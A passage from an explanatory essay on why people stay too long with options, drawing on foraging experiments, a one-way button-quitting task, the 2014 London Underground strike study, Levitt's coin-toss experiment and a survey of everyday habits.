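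Lenow and colleagues measured the size of the error in 65 people, who each spent seven minutes in each of four orchards and earned about a cent per apple. The optimal thresholds for leaving were 6.52 apples with short trips and 5.31 with long ones. People with average stress levels left at about one apple below the optimum in both kinds of orchard.

In the simplified version, lowering the threshold by one apple means harvesting each tree five times instead of four when trips are short, and eight times instead of six when they are long. This reduces earnings by only about 2%. The true error may also be slightly smaller than the measured one, because Lenow and colleagues left out the earliest departures, 190 trees that people had harvested only once. That is roughly one tree in twenty, given about 57 other trees per person.

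Random choice alone is a poor explanation for overharvesting, because a random decision to leave ends the visit, while a random decision to stay adds only one harvest. Suppose a person with the correct threshold of 6.67 apples leaves with probability 1 / (1 + exp(x − 6.67)), where x is the number of apples they expect next. They would average about three harvests per tree instead of four. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions* found that humans and rats varied a great deal in when they left, as if each decision were partly random. If so, something must outweigh the effect of this randomness for people to stay too long.

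### Stress and longer stays

Lenow and colleagues suspected that stress makes people underestimate how good their surroundings are. Before picking apples, 36 participants held an arm in ice water for three minutes, and the other 29 used warm water. All of them had already filled in a questionnaire about stress over the past month, and they gave saliva samples, which the researchers tested for cortisol, a stress hormone.

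People who reported more stress, or whose cortisol rose more, stayed longer. An increase of one standard deviation in reported stress was associated with a leaving threshold about 0.5 apples lower, and the same increase in cortisol change with a threshold about 0.4 apples lower. Being in the ice-water group did not significantly predict a person's threshold.

That last result weakens the case that stress causes longer stays, because the experimenters assigned only group membership. People whose cortisol rises sharply or who report a stressful month may differ from others in many ways.

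Lenow and colleagues also estimated how someone with no reported stress and no change in cortisol would behave, and found no significant departure from the optimum. They suggest that stress could account for all the overharvesting they saw. But the 95% interval for their estimate runs from about 0.75 apples below the optimum to 0.93 above it, so a sizeable bias could remain.

### Impatience and uncertainty

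Impatience is another possible cause, because the apples on the current tree arrive sooner than those on the next one. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* describes overharvesting as almost universal in animals. It reports that rats showed a similar preference for immediate rewards when foraging and when choosing between earlier and later rewards in separate tasks, and that one model of discounting explained both.

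Lenow and colleagues doubt that impatience explains their human results. People received all their money at the end of the session, and human impatience usually appears over days or weeks, not over 6 or 12 seconds. Anderson's bandit experiments also gave little evidence that present bias is the main reason people explore too little.

Harhen and Bornstein offer a more charitable explanation in *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning* (2023). The marginal value theorem assumes that foragers know their environment, but real foragers have to learn it and may have good reason to stay while they are unsure.

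In their task, people dug for gems on planets. Some planets ran out faster than others, but nobody told participants this. *Structure Inference in Complex Environments Improves From Childhood to Adulthood* (Harhen, Budiono and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, in which the first dig on any planet yielded about 100 gems. Each later dig yielded on average 80% of the previous one on rich planets, 50% on neutral ones and 20% on poor ones. Four digs might give 100, 83, 65 and 53 gems on a rich planet, but 100, 18, 4 and 1 on a poor one. The next planet was of the same type 80% of the time.

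Suppose someone lands on a planet without knowing which of three equally likely types it is. A second dig should yield 50 gems on average, which may well be worth staying for, since flying to another planet takes much longer than digging. If the planet turns out to be poor, the dig yields about 20 gems. A forager who had known the planet was poor would have left at once, so the extra dig is overharvesting by the theorem's standard, even though it was a sensible choice.

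The results partly fit this account. In the 2022 paper, the 116 people analysed stayed too long on poor and neutral planets but did not significantly overstay on rich ones. They also overstayed less in the last two of the five blocks than in the first two, as expected if they were learning how the planets differed.

Uncertainty also affects choices in a second way in Harhen and Bornstein's model. The value of leaving is

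V(leave) = γρh

where γ is a discount that gets stronger when people are less sure of their picture of the environment. In the apple example with short trips, γ = 0.85 would lower the leaving threshold from 6.67 to 5.67 apples, about the size of the error that Lenow and colleagues measured.

Discounting in this way is reasonable if a plan based on an inaccurate model of the environment is likely to fail. But in a bandit task, uncertainty about an untried option is often a reason to try it, because the result can improve later choices. The formula for leaving does not include the value of what a person might learn by visiting a new planet. It therefore explains why an uncertain person might stay, but does not show that staying is the best response to uncertainty.

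Harhen and colleagues later gave the task to 252 people aged 8 to 25. Younger participants left planets sooner than adults did. In the model, this was because they had a simpler picture of the environment, in which all the planets were of one kind. That picture leads people to expect a rich planet to run out faster than it does. The researchers had arranged the planets so that people would earn about the same with a simple or complex picture, so leaving early was not necessarily a mistake.

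### Giving up on an option for good

A person who leaves a job often can't get it back. Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues, in *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, studied this kind of decision with 3,632 people recruited online. Each had 100 presses to use on a series of buttons. Each button gave a point with a fixed but unknown probability, and participants were told that every probability was equally likely. They could ask for a new button at any time without penalty, but could never go back to an old one.

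Sukhov and colleagues derived the optimal policy, which is to always stay with a button that has only succeeded and always leave one that has failed at least as often as it has succeeded. For a button with some failures but more successes, the decision depends on how many presses remain.

| Successes | Failures | Expected payoff | Quit if at least this many presses remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 12 |
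| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.71 | 94 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 19 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.53 | 2 |

A button with three successes and one failure has the same expected payoff as one with five successes and two failures. A person following the optimal policy would stay with the first button longer, because less is known about it and it could still turn out to be excellent. With 30 presses left, they should keep the first button and give up the second.

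Participants kept poor buttons too long. When a button's failures exceeded its successes by two, they still kept it about half the time, but they gave up on nearly all such buttons before the gap reached five. People probably persist somewhat longer than this, because Sukhov and colleagues excluded anyone who kept a button until its failures exceeded its successes by 20 or more.

Undervaluing information does not explain this error, because even someone who cared only about the next payoff would switch from a button with one success and three failures (expected payoff 0.33) to a new one (0.50). People may have expected too little from new buttons, been reluctant to give up an option for good, or repeated their last choice. The stakes were also low, at one cent per point.

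People made the opposite error with middling buttons (one to five successes and one to four failures), becoming slightly more likely to quit as their presses ran out. Under the optimal policy, they would have become less willing to quit, because they had less time to benefit from a better button. In the fitted model, having ten fewer presses left raised the odds of quitting by about 6%, whatever the button's record. Hudja and Woods's participants made a similar mistake in two-armed games, switching too little early on and too much later.

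Counting the buttons people tried would not have revealed either error. People tried between 7.7 and 10.7 buttons on average, depending on how good the best ones could be, and the optimal policy tried about nine in simulations where payoff probabilities could be anything from 0 to 1.

### When a strike closes the usual route

These experiments last less than an hour, while commuters can repeat a choice for years. In February 2014, a 48-hour strike closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow commuters before and after the strike. Commuters who had already found their best route should have returned to it when the stations reopened.

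Some commuters did not return to their old routes, and Larcom and colleagues conclude that a significant fraction had not been travelling by their best route. The lasting changes were larger among people who lived where the Underground map is more distorted. The map shows how lines connect rather than how far apart stations are, and by one calculation the distances on it have a correlation of only 0.22 with real distances. Commuters who relied on it could easily miss a short walk that would save them a change of trains.

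The study's important advantage over laboratory tasks is that people chose among routes they cared about, and the strike forced some of them to try alternatives for reasons unrelated to curiosity. But it is hard to tell whether they kept a new route because it was better or out of habit. Strong first-order perseveration could keep a person on the new route even if it were no better. Larcom and colleagues reply that two days is too short for a habit to form. A choice trace that builds up slowly would indeed pull people back to their old route, and perseveration alone would not explain the link with the map.

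The data also end on 15 February, six working days after the strike, so they can't show whether people kept their new routes for months. The sample included only commuters who used the Underground on every working day apart from the strike. That leaves out anyone who found a pleasant walk or boat trip and stopped taking the train, so the study may miss some of the most successful experiments.

Even if some commuters found better routes, they had not necessarily explored too little. Suppose that trying an unfamiliar route takes ten extra minutes and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a way to save two minutes per trip. The expected saving is 0.2 minutes per trip, so it takes 50 more trips to make up for the ten minutes. Someone about to change jobs would do better to stay with the usual route, while someone who expects to make the journey for years would do better to try the other. If a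 strike forced both kinds of commuter to try new routes, a few of each would find a faster one, including some who had been right not to explore.

Larcom and colleagues argued in 2015 that search costs were unlikely to explain the commuters' behaviour, but in the abstract of the published version (2017) they wrote only that search costs "alone" were unlikely to explain it. The evidence that commuters lacked useful information is therefore stronger than the evidence that looking for it would have been worthwhile.

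### Coin tosses for big decisions

Steven Levitt's coin-toss experiment, published in 2021, concerned much larger choices. People who were struggling to decide whether to make a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, tossed a coin online, but did not have to follow the result. For important decisions, compared with people whose coin landed on staying, those whose coin landed on change were more likely to make the change and reported being happier six months later.

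Because the coin was random, the two groups should have been alike at the start. If undecided people had judged their options well, neither group should have ended up happier on average. The difference suggests these people were too reluctant to change.

That reluctance need not come from exploring too little. A person may stay in a bad job because they overestimate how painful it would be to leave, or because they put off unpleasant conversations, even if they know exactly what the alternative is like. People who make a big change may also want to believe that it worked out, which would raise their reported happiness. The experiment involved volunteers who were already torn between staying and leaving, so it is weak evidence about people who had good reasons to stay and weren't considering a change.

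### A survey of everyday exploitation

The term "exploitation bias" has also been used for smaller habits. One student ate about 200 dinners on a street near campus, more than 90% of them at the same four restaurants, and nearly always ordered the same dish at each. The student then ran an online survey to test two explanations. One was that people who exploit heavily are less open to new experiences. The other was present bias, which might lead someone to keep putting off trying a new dish until the next visit.

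The survey asked how often people listened to new songs, tried new restaurants or dishes, and took classes in unfamiliar subjects. The three answers were positively but weakly correlated. Three more questions, about lateness, procrastination and going to bed early before a morning meeting, measured present bias, and a standard personality test measured openness. Neither openness nor present bias was significantly related to how much people said they exploited.

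These results don't rule out either explanation. Three short questions are a rough measure of any tendency, and measurement error makes real relationships harder to detect. People who chose to answer may also differ from those who didn't. More fundamentally, the survey measured how much people said they exploit, with no optimum for judging whether that was too much. Someone who has already tried every restaurant on the street may be right to return to the same four, while someone who keeps trying new ones may be exploring too much.

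Still, the weak correlations agree with the much more careful studies by Anvari and colleagues and Witte and colleagues.

### What makes people leave sooner or try more

A forced trial can correct a false belief, but one trial may not be enough. In the earlier hot stove example, 62% of visitors eventually gave up on the better restaurant. Suppose they had to eat there a certain number of times before deciding for themselves.

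| Obligatory meals | Visitors who eventually give up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 24% |

The first few obligatory meals help most, but requiring meals would also make people return to restaurants that are truly worse. A forced trial is therefore most useful when the person has little to lose and will face the same choice many times, as commuters do. People may also learn less from a forced trial than from a free choice, as Sidarus and colleagues found with instructed choices in the laboratory.

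Changing the goal can have a similar effect without forcing anyone, as it did when Kasper and colleagues asked people to rule out alternatives instead of optimising.

Warning people against staying too long doesn't always stop them. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* compared 52 people with 18 gerbils, using a separate task for each species. The gerbils did not overharvest, but some of the people did, even after they were told that an exhaustive search would hurt their performance.

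Practice with feedback can improve people's choices, but not always by making them explore more. In Sang and colleagues' card game, average scores rose by about 4% from the first ten games to the last ten, mainly because people explored less.

Giving people more choice over where to go next can also make them leave sooner. Hall-McMaster, Dayan and Schuck (2021), in *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior*, had people forage among a limited number of sites that replenished at different rates. When people could choose their next site, they left the current one while it still had more to offer, visited the faster-replenishing sites more often and earned more per unit of time. An optimal forager would also leave sooner in this case, because a person who can go straight to the best alternative has more to gain by leaving, so the result doesn't show that choice reduced a bias towards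 staying.
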